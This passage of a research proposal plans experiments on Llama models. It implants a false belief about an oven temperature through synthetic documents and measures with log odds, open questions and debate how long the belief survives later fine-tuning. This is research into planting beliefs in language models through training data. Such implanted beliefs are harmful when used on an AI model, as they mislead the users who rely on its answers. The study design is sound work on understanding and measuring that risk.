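A first version could use an eight-billion-weight Llama model to save money. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were equally strong or stronger in larger models, so implanting a belief should work in the large model if it works in the small one. Their finding doesn't show whether the belief would last equally long, but a few runs on the 70-billion-weight model could test that afterwards.

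The researchers would train four versions of the model in the first stage:

- one with the standard recipe
- one with the same documents but no web text
- one with short questions and answers about the oven temperature
- a control with documents on a subject unrelated to baking

Each version would then go through the three later datasets in the table, with three random seeds, for 36 runs in total. Searching for oven temperatures and baking terms, then checking a random sample by hand, should catch most accidental contradictions in the first two datasets.

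Tests after 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 600 and 1,250 steps would show the shape of the curve. At each point, the researchers would ask the model 200 questions with 450 °F and 350 °F as the possible answers and record the log odds between the two. Retention is then the share of the gain in log odds, rather than in accuracy, that remains after adjusting for the control.

The researchers would also grade the model's answers to open-ended questions, counting vague ones separately, and give it practical tasks such as programming an oven. Comparing the results would show whether the model stops using the belief before it stops stating it. Debating the model at the start and end of each run would measure how well the belief withstands argument, so the researchers could check whether beliefs that hold up in debate also survive later training. They would need at least ten claims of varying plausibility,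 because they couldn't find a correlation from a single claim.

Three results would contradict parts of the forecast. If the standard version keeps less than half its gain after training on the filtered conversations, the estimate for chat is too optimistic. If most of the loss comes after step 300, the prediction of rapid early forgetting is wrong for implanted beliefs. If the model trained on short questions keeps as large a share of its gain as the one trained on documents, the documents' extra volume and context did not make the belief more durable.
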